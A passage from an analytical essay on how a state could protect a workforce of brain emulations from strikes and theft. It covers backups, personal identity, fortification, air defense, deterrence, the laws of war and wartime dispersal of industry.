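The owner has to weigh the protection each extra copy adds against the risk of theft. Suppose that a strike has a 30 percent chance of destroying any given store of snapshots, that a thief has a 2 percent chance per year of getting into it, and that the outcomes at different stores are independent. These numbers are invented. With full copies in *n* stores, the chance that a strike destroys them all is 0.3^*n*, and the chance of at least one theft in a year is 1 − 0.98^*n*.

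One copy carries a 30 percent risk of destruction and a 2 percent risk of theft. With three copies, the risk of losing them all falls to 2.7 percent, but the risk that at least one is stolen rises to 5.9 percent. With ten copies, total destruction is almost impossible, but the risk of theft reaches 18 percent. After the first few, each additional copy adds little protection from bombs and raises the risk of theft by nearly two percentage points.

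Cryptography can improve this tradeoff. The owner can encrypt a snapshot and divide it and its key among five sites so that any two can rebuild it, while one alone reveals nothing useful. To erase the person, a strike must destroy at least four sites (a 3.1 percent chance), and to steal the snapshot, a thief must get into at least two (a 0.4 percent chance). This protects against bombs about as well as three full copies do, with a much lower risk of theft. In practice, though, one disloyal administrator might have access to all five sites. The method also protects only stored copies, because an emulation has to be decrypted while it runs.

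An emulation's size also makes it harder to steal. At ten gigabits per second, a thief would need 37 days to copy 4 petabytes, and someone would probably notice. But if engineers compressed an emulation enough to run on a single chip, a thief could copy its 80 gigabytes in about a minute.

Stealing copies of the emulations could harm their owner more than bombing the data center. Bombing only delays the owner's work, while a thief with the software and enough chips could run the same workforce. The emulated scientists might refuse to cooperate, but the thief could restart each one from the same snapshot and try a different threat or lie every time. The owner would still have every emulation and might not know that it had lost its lead.

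### Death or amnesia

Suppose a missile destroys a running emulation and the owner restarts it from a copy made the day before. If the emulation ran at five times human speed, the restarted copy lacks five days of experience. Whether this counts as a death or only as memory loss depends on one's view of what makes a person the same over time.

Hanson expects emulations to see the end of a short-lived copy as choosing to forget a part of themselves, rather than as a death. In his book, these copies, which he calls spurs, do most of the emulations' work. An emulation makes a spur at the start of a working day and ends or retires it when the day is over. Many spurs do a single task that takes a subjective hour.

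Derek Parfit provided the best-known philosophical support for this view. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagined a machine that scans him and builds an exact replica on Mars, but leaves the original on Earth with only a few days to live. Parfit argued that the original's situation is about as good as ordinary survival, because what matters is that someone continues his memories, character and plans. He compared it to being still awake after taking a sleeping pill that will erase all memory of the last half hour before sleep. Few people would say that someone in that position is about to die.

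Critics of this view reply that a copy elsewhere is no comfort to the emulation about to be destroyed, since the copy would not feel the blow. Bernard Williams developed this intuition in *The Self and the Future* (1970) with a case in which you are told that you will be tortured tomorrow, but that someone will erase your memories first. Most people would still be afraid, which suggests that our fear for ourselves does not depend only on memory. An emulation that sees a missile coming could have the same fear, even if its backup is recent.

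The amount of lost time should matter even to someone who agrees with Parfit, because on his view the connections between a person's earlier and later selves can be stronger or weaker. Losing five days is like having a bad concussion. An emulation that runs at 1,000x and is copied daily could lose almost three years, which might include a marriage or a change of politics. *The Slow Death of the Self* (2016), a post on the longevity blog Fight Aging!, claims that people lose 98 percent of what they experience within a few weeks. The post treats this forgetting as a slow loss of the self that people accept only because they are used to it, so it gives little reason to dismiss the lost days as trivial.

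A strike also differs from the end of a spur because the emulation did not agree to it. A spur knows from the start that it has an hour and plans accordingly, whereas the victims of a bombing expect to continue, and some may be in the middle of work or friendships that their restored copies know nothing about. If all of a person's snapshots are gone too, that person has died on either view.

The first emulations would probably lean toward Hanson's view. Hanson expects the first scans to destroy the brain, so volunteers must either believe they would survive as a copy or be willing to die for the project. The owner can select further by copying whoever minds the danger least. A critic on the economics website Econlib (2016) asked why the people copied would not mostly be "humble workaholics" who serve their employers without complaint. A government recruiting for a campus within missile range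 would have good reason to seek such people.

Emulated scientists who think of a strike as amnesia could keep working through an air raid, and the threat of bombing would barely affect their morale. Those who think of it as death might demand copies every few minutes, insist on moving out of range or refuse to work. In either case, a bombed campus does no research until its owner finds more chips. A rival's leaders might also find it easier to order the attack if they believed that everyone inside except the human staff had a backup.

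## Protecting a site: fortification, air defense and the threat of retaliation

A state that fears an attack on its emulations can try to protect each campus by fortifying it, shooting down incoming weapons or threatening to retaliate. Most data centers start with little protection because their designers planned for burglars and equipment faults. Amy Dunton (2025), writing for the Security Industry Association, a trade group, reported that many operators spend 5 percent or less of the building budget on physical protection. Large companies that build at scale sometimes spend less than 1 percent. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), calls the largest sites difficult to hide and extremely costly to secure against physical attack.

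### Screens, shells and compartments

The cheapest measures protect equipment outside the computer halls. Peter Judge of the Uptime Institute, quoted by Interfax-Ukraine, suggests screens around generators and ventilation units, and nets that make the site harder to see from the air. Ukraine has gone further and built concrete shells around many of its large transformers. These shells can stop fragments and small drones, but not a ballistic missile or a heavy bomb. Cooling units are harder to enclose than transformers because they need a large flow of air.

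Dividing a site into compartments limits the damage from any attack that gets through its defenses. In March 2021 a fire at the French company OVHcloud's site in Strasbourg destroyed one of four buildings and part of a second. According to Rough, the fire took about 3.6 million websites offline. The other two buildings did not burn, but they also went offline because the whole site lost power, and OVHcloud needed days to restart them.

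A campus with 36 emulations could give each one its own hall, power supply and cooling plant, so that hits on three halls would stop only three emulations. Dozens of small cooling plants would cost more to build and run than a few large ones, but the owner might accept the extra cost.

Oleksandr Olshansky, the president of MiroHost, doubts that any of this would save a data center in a war zone. He told Stokel-Walker that no fire suppression system is meant to cope with a direct hit by a bomb, missile or drone. Real protection might require building the site deep underground, which he considers unrealistic.

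### Why a buried campus still needs the surface

Underground data centers already exist, but they are small compared with what an emulation workforce would need. The Swedish internet company Bahnhof runs one in a former civil defense bunker under 30 meters of granite in Stockholm. One of the largest, the Lefdal Mine Datacenter in Norway, occupies an old mine beside a fjord. Its developers planned for up to about 200 megawatts, enough for seven emulations. Reaching a gigawatt would take five such mines.

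Digging need not cost much compared with the chips. At 100 kilowatts per rack, a gigawatt campus has at most 10,000 racks. If each rack needs ten square meters of floor, including aisles and electrical rooms, and the halls are eight meters high, builders must remove 800,000 cubic meters of rock. At an assumed $500 per cubic meter, digging would cost $400 million, about 1.3 percent of the $30 billion that Stargate UAE's one-gigawatt data center is expected to cost.

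Time is a bigger problem for a state in a race. xAI had the first part of Colossus running in an existing factory 122 days after it began work there. If digging delays a campus by two years and the largest sites keep doubling every seven months, those sites will grow about tenfold during the delay.

Heat sets a physical limit on fortification, whatever the budget. Almost all the electricity that a computer uses turns into heat, so a site that draws one gigawatt must get rid of about one gigawatt of heat, whether it is above ground or under a mountain. The rock around a buried site cannot absorb this for long, because granite conducts heat slowly. After a month, shedding the heat into the rock would require about 35 square kilometers of tunnel wall, kept 30 degrees Celsius hotter than the surrounding rock.

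The heat therefore has to leave through openings. If air carries it away and warms by 15 degrees, the site needs 55,000 cubic meters of air per second. At five meters per second, that requires 11,000 square meters of intake openings and about the same area for exhaust. An attacker could see openings this large from space and could shut down the site by hitting them, even if no bomb could reach its halls.

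Water carries heat better than air. If it warms by ten degrees, 24 cubic meters per second is enough to remove the heat, and two pipes three meters wide can deliver that. A mine beside a deep fjord could keep its pumps inside the mountain and its intakes under water. This is probably the best location for a fortified campus, but few such sites exist, and the power lines and gas turbines would still be at the surface. A nuclear reactor inside the mountain would remove the need for them, but it would produce about two gigawatts of extra heat for each gigawatt of electricity.

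A buried site could also store cold water to survive a short interruption in cooling. If the water could warm by 40°C, absorbing a gigawatt of heat for one day would take about half a million cubic meters, or 200 Olympic swimming pools. This would help against damage that crews can repair within a day, but not against repeated attacks.

### Fordow

The best recent test of burial as a defense is Fordow, an Iranian uranium enrichment plant whose halls lie an estimated 80 to 90 meters inside a mountain. In June 2025 Israel bombed Iran for nine days but had no bomb heavy enough to destroy the plant. On 22 June American B-2 bombers dropped twelve 13.6-tonne bombs on it, the largest bunker-busting bombs in the American arsenal. No other country is known to have both such a bomb and an aircraft that can carry it over a long distance.

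American officials disagreed about the result. President Trump said the strikes had obliterated Iran's enrichment sites. A preliminary Defense Intelligence Agency report, leaked within days, estimated that they had delayed the nuclear program by only a few months. The CIA director then said Iran would need years to rebuild several key facilities, and in July the Pentagon put the delay at up to two years.

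These estimates differ partly because some concern Fordow and others concern the whole program, which could recover sooner using uranium and centrifuges kept elsewhere, even if Fordow were out of action for years. Rafael Grossi, who heads the International Atomic Energy Agency, thought the centrifuges at Fordow were no longer working, since they spin very fast and cannot tolerate strong vibration. His inspectors could not enter Fordow to check in the months after the strike. Grossi also said Iran could be enriching uranium again within months.

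Unlike the centrifuges at Fordow, chips have no fast-spinning parts, and builders could mount the racks on springs, as the American military did with the buildings in its Cheyenne Mountain command post. The hardware in an emulation campus as deep as Fordow might therefore survive a similar attack in better condition. But the campus would be easier to shut down, because Fordow needed a few megawatts at most and could manage with narrow ventilation shafts, while a gigawatt campus needs hundreds of times as much power and cooling.

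Burial thus reduces the number of states that can destroy the chips, but the emulations would still stop when the surface equipment failed.

### The price of air defense

In a Council on Foreign Relations analysis, Connor Martin points out that data centers cannot move away from a threat, whereas American B-1 bombers did so when they left Britain in October. A data center's defenders must therefore shoot down whatever approaches. The table gives rough public estimates from 2025 and 2026.

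| Item | Approximate price |
|---|---|
| Ukrainian interceptor drone | $1,000–5,000 |
| Shahed-type attack drone | $20,000–50,000 |
| Patriot PAC-3 MSE interceptor missile | $4 million |
| Patriot battery with its missiles | Over $1 billion |
| One-gigawatt AI campus | $30 billion or more |

A campus costs as much as about 860,000 attack drones at $35,000 each. One day of its computing time, worth about $34 million, equals the price of almost a thousand drones, so an attacker can afford to lose nearly every drone it sends.

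The campus is also valuable enough to justify expensive defenses. Suppose 100 drones attack and the defenders fire two Patriot missiles at each. They would spend $800 million to stop a raid that cost $3.5 million, but that is still under 3 percent of the value of the campus. Supply is a more serious limit than money, because 200 missiles are about a third of what the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, delivered in 2025. The defenders would also need those missiles for cities and air bases. RUSI notes that Iran's strikes on data centers served to deplete the Gulf states' air defense stocks.

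Interceptor drones make defense much cheaper. Using three against each of 100 attacking drones, at $3,000 apiece, would cost $900,000. They can stop slow drones but not ballistic missiles, so a site within range of both also needs missile defenses.

Even a good air defense lets some weapons through. In a raid of 100 drones, a defense that stops 95 percent lets five through on average. One that stops 99 percent lets one through on average and has only a 37 percent chance of stopping them all. The Gulf states intercepted the vast majority of Iran's missiles and drones, but the attacks still put several data centers out of service for months. Air defense therefore works best when the site is also divided into compartments, so that it can survive a few hits.

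A data center campus in the middle of the United States faces few drones from abroad, but an enemy could attack it with intercontinental missiles. The country has 44 ground-based interceptors to stop such missiles, and it designed the system for a small attack by a state such as North Korea. Russia or China could launch far more warheads than it was designed to stop.

### Who may shoot

Data center companies cannot legally provide most of this defense themselves. Judge recommends radar, cameras and radio sensors to detect approaching drones, but aviation law usually bans operators from jamming drones or shooting them down without official permission. Some newer drones transmit no control signals, so radio sensors may miss them and jammers may have no effect. In the United States, Congress extended powers against drones to state and local police in December 2025, but not to private companies.

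Some firms hope to sell protection anyway. ServerNews' *Impact Drones готовит автономные дроны-перехватчики для защиты ЦОД* (2026) describes a San Francisco startup's plan to guard data centers, airports and power grids with autonomous interceptor drones. Its customers would presumably need government permission to use the drones.

Martin wants the industry to account for drones and missiles when designing data centers, since its security standards mostly concern intruders. Mint's *Decoded*, which summarizes his analysis, says that complete protection against military attack is difficult, so recovery plans are essential. It adds that governments may have to relax rules that keep data inside their borders, and that underground sites and data centers in space face large technical and commercial obstacles. Russia is trying to address the threat through regulation, but The Record reports that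 new requirements for data centers may be hard to meet because much of the country's capacity is around Moscow and St. Petersburg, which Ukrainian drones increasingly reach.

Other proposals would make governments responsible for protecting data centers. *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, from the Washington research center CSIS, notes that technology companies have no armies or air defenses and calls for an American deterrence policy that covers data. In *Data Is Physical; Its Security Must Be, Too*, Taylar Rajic (2026), also of CSIS, urges policymakers to consider how to protect the buildings that daily life depends on. The Atlantic Council (2026) recommends that Ukraine classify cloud systems as critical infrastructure, which would give their sites priority for air defense, energy and reconstruction money.

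The operators of an emulation campus would probably not have to ask for such priority. A government that expected its emulations to win a war would station soldiers and missiles at its campuses from the start. If it had ten to thirty campuses, a Patriot battery for each would cost $10 billion to $30 billion in total, about what it paid for one campus.

### Would fear of retaliation protect the sites?

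Vogt and Kollars write in their Modern War Institute article that most American and Chinese data centers are on home soil, which protects them from "all but the most aggressive strategic attacks". A rival that bombed a campus in Iowa or Inner Mongolia would be attacking a nuclear power. This protection costs the owner nothing extra and covers the cooling plant as well as the chips.

Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of Scale AI) doubted that the threat of retaliation would protect data centers in an AI race. Their paper *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argued that any great power would sabotage a rival's AI projects rather than let it gain an insurmountable lead. It might start by degrading the projects covertly, and would eventually damage the data centers. They called the resulting standoff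 Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction (MAD).

Under mutual assured destruction (MAD), each side refrains from attacking because the other would retaliate, and this threat helps protect a data center. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* points out that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) does not rely mainly on retaliatory strikes. Under MAIM, a state is supposed to refrain from racing ahead because its rival could wreck the project, so the project's data centers have to remain vulnerable. *Superintelligence Strategy* also recommends building AI sites far from population centers. This would spare civilians in an attack, but it might also make an attack easier to order, since fewer deaths would give the victim less reason to retaliate.

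A rival's choice depends on how much it fears waiting. Let *w* be the chance that waiting ends in the rival's defeat, *s* the chance that a strike stops the emulations for long enough to prevent this, and *r* the chance that the strike provokes ruinous retaliation. If defeat and ruin are equally bad, attacking is the better choice when

r + (1 − r)(1 − s)w < w

which simplifies to

r < sw / (1 − (1 − s)w)

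With *w* at 20 percent and *s* at 50 percent, the rival should attack only if the risk of ruinous retaliation is below 11 percent. If *w* rises to 80 percent, it should attack at any risk below 67 percent. The threat of retaliation therefore deters least when the emulation workforce looks most dangerous. Fortification can partly offset this. If it cuts the strike's chance of working to 10 percent while *w* stays at 80 percent, the limit falls from 67 percent to 29 percent. All these probabilities are invented, and real leaders might well consider nuclear ruin much worse than defeat, which would make them more cautious.

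Critics of MAIM mostly doubt that a rival could see enough to act in time. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that the standoff is stable only while states can monitor and sabotage each other's projects. Both conditions probably hold today, because training a leading AI model takes many thousands of chips, but this could change. Each project's security would also have to be strong enough to keep out criminals and terrorists but weak enough to let rival states in. Peter Wildeford is similarly skeptical in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*.

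From above, a campus that runs emulations would look the same as an AI campus that answers customers' questions. This could protect a secret emulation campus, because a rival might learn its purpose only from spies, or from a sudden run of new weapons, when it was already late to strike. But a rival might also mistake an ordinary AI site for an emulation campus and start a war by attacking it.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied to the critics that states would probably threaten sabotage whether or not anyone approved of the doctrine. They argued that the right stabilizing measures could turn this impulse into deterrence.

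RAND, an American research institute that does much of its work for the military, has looked for ways to make attack less tempting. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) assessed the MAIM proposal in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, and two of them have since proposed alternatives. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr favors mutual restraint, assurances and resilience over threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) draw on the Cold War, when missile submarines and hardened silos made a disarming first strike less promising. They want an AI industry resilient enough that a rival has little to gain by attacking it.

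The wars of 2026 give only partial evidence on whether the threat of retaliation protects data centers. Russia's thousands of nuclear warheads did not deter Ukraine from bombing three Yandex sites deep inside Russia, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. But the two countries had been at war for years and were already striking each other's cities, so one more raid added little risk. In an example of deterrence from the same war, Russia destroyed MiroHost's building in Kyiv but did not attack the company's spare machines in NATO countries.

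Threats of retaliation work less well against sabotage, because the victim may not know whom to punish. Rough points out that ships severed cables in the Baltic Sea in 2023 and 2024 under suspicious circumstances, and that Sweden responded to a later case by investigating and seizing a vessel. He wants the United States to say in advance which attacks on its cloud infrastructure would justify a military response. Such limits might deter a missile strike on an emulation campus, but they would also show a saboteur how much damage he could do without starting a war.

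### When a data center is a lawful target

Under the law of armed conflict, as Mačák described it, a data center is a lawful target only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would offer a definite military advantage. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* considers the first condition fairly easy to meet. A site that processes intelligence or runs military AI meets this condition, but one that only stores park rangers' personnel records does not. Because legality depends on how each building is used, not on its owner's contracts, Iran's declaration that eighteen technology companies were legitimate targets could not make all their data centers lawful targets.

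The second part depends on the circumstances. If the armed forces have finished training an AI model at a data center and no longer use or plan to use the site, its past role does not make it a target. Having backups elsewhere, however, does not keep a data center from being a target. According to UNIDIR, an attacker must assess the military advantage without regard to backups. According to Just Security, backups reduce the advantage but do not eliminate it, which matters when the attacker weighs it against the harm to civilians.

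A campus that designs weapons for the current war would clearly qualify as a military objective, but one that does basic research is a harder case. The American military's law of war manual says that the military advantage from an attack need not be immediate but must be more than speculative. An attacker that bombed a campus of emulated mathematicians because their work might lead to a weapon in ten years would have a weak legal case, even if its leaders feared that campus most.

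Doubt about a site's status should protect it, since on the prevailing view an attacker who is unsure must treat a building as civilian. Lawyers still disagree about Iran's strikes on Amazon. *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Opinio Juris, 2026) considers them likely war crimes, while a Just Security article finds too little public information for a definite judgment. Calling a site critical infrastructure does not affect this question because, according to another Just Security article, the law has no list of protected objects and words such as "critical" and "essential" carry no legal weight.

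Mixed use makes the assessment harder because, according to Lawfare, cloud companies often handle military and civilian data on the same machines and separate them by software. The United States and Israel treat a building that cannot be attacked in parts as wholly military once it qualifies as a target. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that an attacker must still count damage to the civilian parts. If six of a building's emulations designed missiles and thirty studied cancer, only the Red Cross view would require an attacker to count damage to the hardware running those thirty.

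The defender also has duties. Just Security suggests keeping military work out of data centers that serve civilians, as South Korea does with a separate defense data center. *Data Centers at War* (Klonowska and Schmitt, 2026) stresses that peacetime decisions about where to put data centers and how to protect them may determine the danger to civilians later.

### If the emulations counted as civilians

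No treaty treats software as a person. If an attacker destroyed a running emulation today, the law would count the broken chips as damage to property, and lawyers disagree on whether data is an object. If states came to recognize emulations as people, a campus that did military work would remain a lawful target, as an arms factory is, but the attacker would have to weigh the loss of civilian life against the military advantage.

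Emulated engineers would probably remain civilians, as workers in an arms factory do. They could lose their protection by taking a direct part in the fighting, for example by steering a drone. Their owner could also enlist them, which would make them lawful targets.

The number of emulations would then matter as much for the law as for research. A court might not find 36 deaths excessive if the attack stopped a program that was about to win the war. With the compressed designs, a gigawatt campus would hold 7,000 emulations, or 700,000 if each fitted on a single chip. Few military gains could justify killing so many. An unscrupulous owner might therefore add thousands of civilian emulations to a weapons campus, although the law forbids using civilians as shields.

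Backups would reduce this legal protection. If every emulation had a recent snapshot in another country, an attacker could argue that the strike killed nobody and erased only a few days of each victim's memory. Whether lawyers accepted this would depend on the dispute between Parfit and his critics. The owner could therefore have to choose between keeping its scientists alive through backups and having a stronger legal case against bombing them.

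Recognizing emulations as civilians would also affect how an attacker could legally strike. An attacker must take feasible precautions to spare civilians, and cutting a campus's power harms its emulations less than burning its data halls. If both methods offered about the same military advantage, the law would require the attacker to cut the power.

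## Spreading emulations over many sites

A state that cannot make any one campus safe can spread its emulations over so many sites that a rival cannot disable them all. How well this works depends on how many sites the rival can hit, how fast crews repair them, and whether the sites fail separately or together.

### How much survives an attack

Suppose a state divides its emulations equally among *N* sites, and each site has the same probability *q* of surviving an attack, whatever happens to the others. On average a share *q* of the workforce survives, however many sites there are. The number of sites changes only how far the result can stray from that average. The chance of losing everything is

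(1 − q)^N

The table takes *q* as 50 percent.

| Sites | Average share surviving | Chance of losing everything | Chance that less than 30% survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 50% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 10 | 50% | 0.1% | 5.5% |
| 30 | 50% | One in a billion | 0.8% |

An owner with a single site also has an even chance of losing nothing. With ten sites, that chance falls to one in a thousand. The owner is then far less likely to lose the whole workforce, but almost certain to lose a good part of it.

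This model fits a rival with enough weapons to attack every site. A rival with fewer weapons may be able to disable only *m* of the *N* sites, and then the surviving share is 1 − *m*/*N*. If *m* is five, a workforce on five sites loses everything, one on ten sites loses half, and one on thirty loses a sixth. Against such a rival, dispersal raises the average surviving share as well as narrowing the range of outcomes.

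In a long war the rival can keep attacking. If it disables one site a week and each site stays down for *r* weeks, about *r* sites are down at any given time. If repairs took 27 days, as at the Metcalf substation, a workforce spread over thirty sites would have about four down, which is a small loss. Amazon's sites in the Gulf were still offline after six and a half months, and if repairs took that long, about 28 of the thirty would be down. Fast repairs can therefore matter more than a few extra sites.

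### When sites fail together

The figure of one in a billion is far too optimistic, because real sites share weaknesses. Let *c* be the chance that some common cause stops every site at once. The chance of losing everything is then

c + (1 − c)(1 − q)^N

If *c* is 5 percent and *q* is 50 percent, the chance of total loss is 5.1 percent with ten sites and 5.0 percent with thirty, so the twenty additional sites barely reduce that chance. These values of *c* and *q* are invented, but the chance of total loss can't fall below *c* whatever the true values are.

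Data centers at different sites can fail together if they share an electricity grid. According to a paper on AI power supply quoted in Lockwood's *Multicluster training*, the machines for one large job may fill "multiple datacenters in the same grid". Sites can also fail together if they share a supplier of cooling controllers or are attacked within days of each other, as in Ukraine's campaign against Yandex.

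Another weakness is that emulations would probably all run on the same program, so a faulty update could stop them all, wherever they were. If most of the workforce were copies of a few people, a rival who found a way to mislead or disable one copy might be able to do the same to thousands.

To lower *c*, the owner has to make the sites different from one another. It could put them on separate power grids and buy equipment from several suppliers, which costs money. It could also install each software update at a few sites a week before the rest, at very little cost.

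### Sites for large and small emulations

At the central estimate of 28 megawatts per emulation, a workforce of 360 emulations would fill ten one-gigawatt campuses. The table shows how far the owner could divide this workforce among sites in each of the three cost cases. The last column scales the $30 billion price of a one-gigawatt AI campus in proportion to power.

| Case | Power for 360 emulations | Smallest site, holding one emulation | Cost of that site |
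|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 chips each | 10 GW | 28 MW | $840 million |
| 100 chips each | 50 MW | 140 kW | $4.2 million |
| 1 chip each | 0.5 MW | 1.4 kW | $42,000 |

In the first case, even a site with a single emulation is an industrial building that costs as much as 24,000 attack drones, so no rival would spare it to save money. The site might be hard to recognize, however. Vogt and Kollars, in their Modern War Institute article, count more than ten thousand data centers worldwide, and a conventional one can draw 20 megawatts or more. The owner would still have to keep the chip deliveries and power contracts for all 360 sites secret, because one leaked list could expose every site.

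If each emulation needed only one chip, all 360 would fit in an ordinary building and draw about as much power as a large supermarket. The owner could also put one in each of 360 houses. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* gives 60 megabits per second as a typical upload speed for a home connection. At that speed, an 80-gigabyte snapshot would take three hours to send to a backup site, while a 4-petabyte one would take 17 years. The obvious objection is theft, since every house would contain a copy worth stealing.

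Even if each emulation were small, the whole workforce would still take up a lot of hardware. A state with ten gigawatts of hardware would have no reason to stop at 360 emulations if it could run seven million. It would fill its large campuses again, and a rival could bomb them as before. The state could hide only a core of a few hundred emulations, such as its best weapons designers. This core could keep working after an attack, but it would be a tiny fraction of the original workforce.

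### Links between distant sites

AI companies have begun to train single models across several data centers, which shows what long-distance links can do. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* works out a plan for a ten-gigawatt training run in the eastern United States. The plan divides the run among 23 sites beside existing gas power plants, each with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare, and connects them with a 4,800-kilometer ring of optical fiber.

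1. Every site holds a full copy of the model and processes its own part of a large batch of text. This takes about five seconds.

2. Each site calculates how the model should change. The sites then combine their results around the ring. For the model that Epoch imagines, with 72 trillion parameters, this means sending about 1.1 petabits over each link.

3. All the sites update their copies and start the next batch.

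A signal takes 24 milliseconds to go around the ring. With links of 6 petabits per second, thirty times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable, the whole exchange takes about 220 milliseconds. At worst, it would lengthen a 100-day run by five days. Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million, less than 1 percent of the data centers' construction cost, even excluding chips.

No one has carried out the plan, but parts of it have precedents. Epoch AI reports that Nvidia tested a similar method between two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart, on a model with 340 billion parameters. According to Lockwood, OpenAI has confirmed that it trained GPT-4.5 on more than one cluster.

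The chips running one emulation at 5x speed have to exchange spikes every 20 microseconds, which is 250,000 times as often as the sites in Epoch's plan exchange results. The plan therefore gives no reason to think that an owner could split one emulation among distant sites. Separate emulations need much less communication with each other. They would exchange speech, documents and code as colleagues do, and the heaviest traffic would be backups. An average site in Epoch's plan has 435 megawatts, enough for about 15 emulations. Sending a full 4-petabyte copy of each one every day would take under 6 terabits per second. A single pair of fibers in Epoch's design carries 51 terabits per second, and the design has 120 pairs.

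Emulations also cope better than a training run with the loss of a site. In Epoch's training run, every site waits for the others before each update, so a broken link or a fire at one site can hold up all 23 until engineers rearrange the work. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) describes a Google DeepMind method that loosens this dependence and needs less bandwidth. Emulations wouldn't need such a method to keep running at the surviving sites. If the rival destroyed five of the 23 sites, 78 percent of the emulations would carry on, although they would have to do without their colleagues' work.

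### What dispersal costs

Distance barely slows communication between emulations running at 5x. A message and its reply take 24 milliseconds in total to travel between opposite sides of Epoch's ring, which feels like about an eighth of a second at that speed. At 1,000x, the same delay feels like 24 seconds, so each team would have to stay at one site, though different teams could be at different sites.

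Smaller sites may even be easier to power. According to Epoch AI, utilities take over 55 months to process a connection of 200 megawatts or more, and they hesitate to build lines for one huge customer that might go bankrupt. A site just under 200 megawatts could hold seven emulations. The article also cites an estimate that American grids could supply another 76 gigawatts to data centers if they cut their demand for 22 hours a year.

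Companies prefer large campuses because dispersal means more permits in more jurisdictions and more places that need skilled staff. Epoch AI expects developers to spread out only when they cannot get enough power in one place. It has also found that the record for computing power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. A state that wanted its emulations dispersed would have to pay or order companies to build against this trend. In an article on training, Epoch AI considers spreading the work over a thousand sites or more and sees little benefit in sites that small "except perhaps for concealing them", which might be reason enough for a state at war.

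Guarding the sites is the largest expense of dispersal. A Patriot battery at each of 23 sites would add at least $23 billion to the roughly $300 billion that ten gigawatts of AI data centers cost. Batteries for 360 single-emulation sites would cost more than the sites themselves. The owner of a widely dispersed workforce would therefore have to leave most sites without missile defenses and rely on the number of sites for protection.

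### German aircraft factories

Germany carried out the best-documented dispersal of an industry under bombing. According to the US Strategic Bombing Survey's *Aircraft Division Industry Report* (1947), the official in charge planned to divide 27 main aircraft plants into 729 small ones. By the end of the war, companies had moved into about 300 of them. Aircraft engine makers spread from 51 plants to 249 locations between April and August 1944.

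Meanwhile, the number of aircraft the German air force accepted rose from 15,596 in 1942 to 39,807 in 1944, according to the US Strategic Bombing Survey's summary report. The report attributes the rise to the industry's division into small units "comparatively immune from attack", as well as to spare capacity and better management. But officials had planned the increase before the heaviest raids. The Survey's aircraft report estimates that between July 1943 and December 1944 Germany built 53,000 aircraft and lost some 18,000, about half to direct damage and half to dispersal and the inefficiency that followed. On these figures, dispersal reduced output by about an eighth of what the industry could have built. The Survey thought that Germany would probably have lost as many aircraft or more without dispersal.

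A German official estimated that dispersed production needed 20 percent more workers, many of them to move and inspect parts. Junkers, one of the largest manufacturers, spent about 50 million Reichsmarks on its moves and lost three months of engine production when it transferred the work to tunnels at Nordhausen.

Dispersal made German aircraft production more vulnerable to attacks on railways. Factories hundreds of kilometers apart made wings, tails and fuselages that had to be brought together for assembly, and the parts stopped arriving once bombing had disrupted transport. The US Strategic Bombing Survey wrote that "dispersal defeated itself", and it found the same effect throughout German industry. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Survey called the attack on transportation "the decisive blow" to the German economy.

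An emulation workforce would be less exposed to this failure. Each emulation is complete in itself and can send its designs by fiber instead of rail. But emulations need constant electricity, so the grid would be the closest equivalent of the railways. A rival that found the sites too numerous to attack would probably attack power lines next.

A bigger difference is that most German aircraft plants had spare capacity. They worked a single shift before 1944, so a company that lost half its machines could run the rest for twice as long. Emulations already work day and night, so losing a site reduces output until their owner finds other chips.

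Synthetic oil plants, which made fuel from coal, were too large and complex to break up easily. Leuna, the biggest, had one of the heaviest concentrations of anti-aircraft guns in Europe and thousands of repair workers, but it averaged 9 percent of its capacity from the first of 22 attacks until the end of the war. A single emulation resembles Leuna because its chips must stay together, but a workforce of hundreds could be spread over many sites, as the aircraft industry was.

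The Germans also hid factories in forests. At Horgau, near Augsburg, 845 people assembled parts of jet fighters in 21 wooden buildings with green roofs under the treetops. Another forest factory took two months to build and cost 700,000 Reichsmarks. An underground plant had cost almost six times as much and was still unfinished after ten months. The Allies never found the exact location of any forest factory. They also underestimated German production in 1944 by nearly half, partly because they had lost track of where it took place.

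Trees would hide an emulation site much less well than they hid the jet factory at Horgau. Horgau had 25,000 square feet of floor, a quarter of the historical data center average given in Martin's Council on Foreign Relations analysis. More importantly, it gave off little heat. A site for one emulation has to shed 28 megawatts of heat, and its cooling equipment needs open air. Only the strongly compressed emulations could be hidden the way the jet factories were.

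### The Soviet evacuation

The Soviet Union moved its factories with little warning during the Second World War. It evacuated 1,523 large defense enterprises in 1941 and 1942, according to *Wartime Evacuation of Soviet Civilians, 1941-1943*, from Seventeen Moments in Soviet History. They went mainly to the Urals, western Siberia and Central Asia in two waves, the first from June to December 1941 and the second in the summer and fall of 1942.

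Moving the factories reduced Soviet production for months at the worst point of the war. Harrison (1992), in *Barbarossa*, reports that aircraft output fell from over 2,200 a month in the third quarter of 1941 to just over 1,000 in the fourth. If production had held steady, the Soviet Union would have had about 3,600 more aircraft that autumn, or about seven weeks' output at the earlier rate. Production of the main medium and heavy tanks fell from 540 a month to 400. In December, factories delivered 39 percent of the planned aircraft and 24 percent of the planned aircraft engines. Growth resumed early in 1942. These are national totals, so they don't show how long a typical factory stood idle, and shortages of steel and electricity also contributed to the fall.

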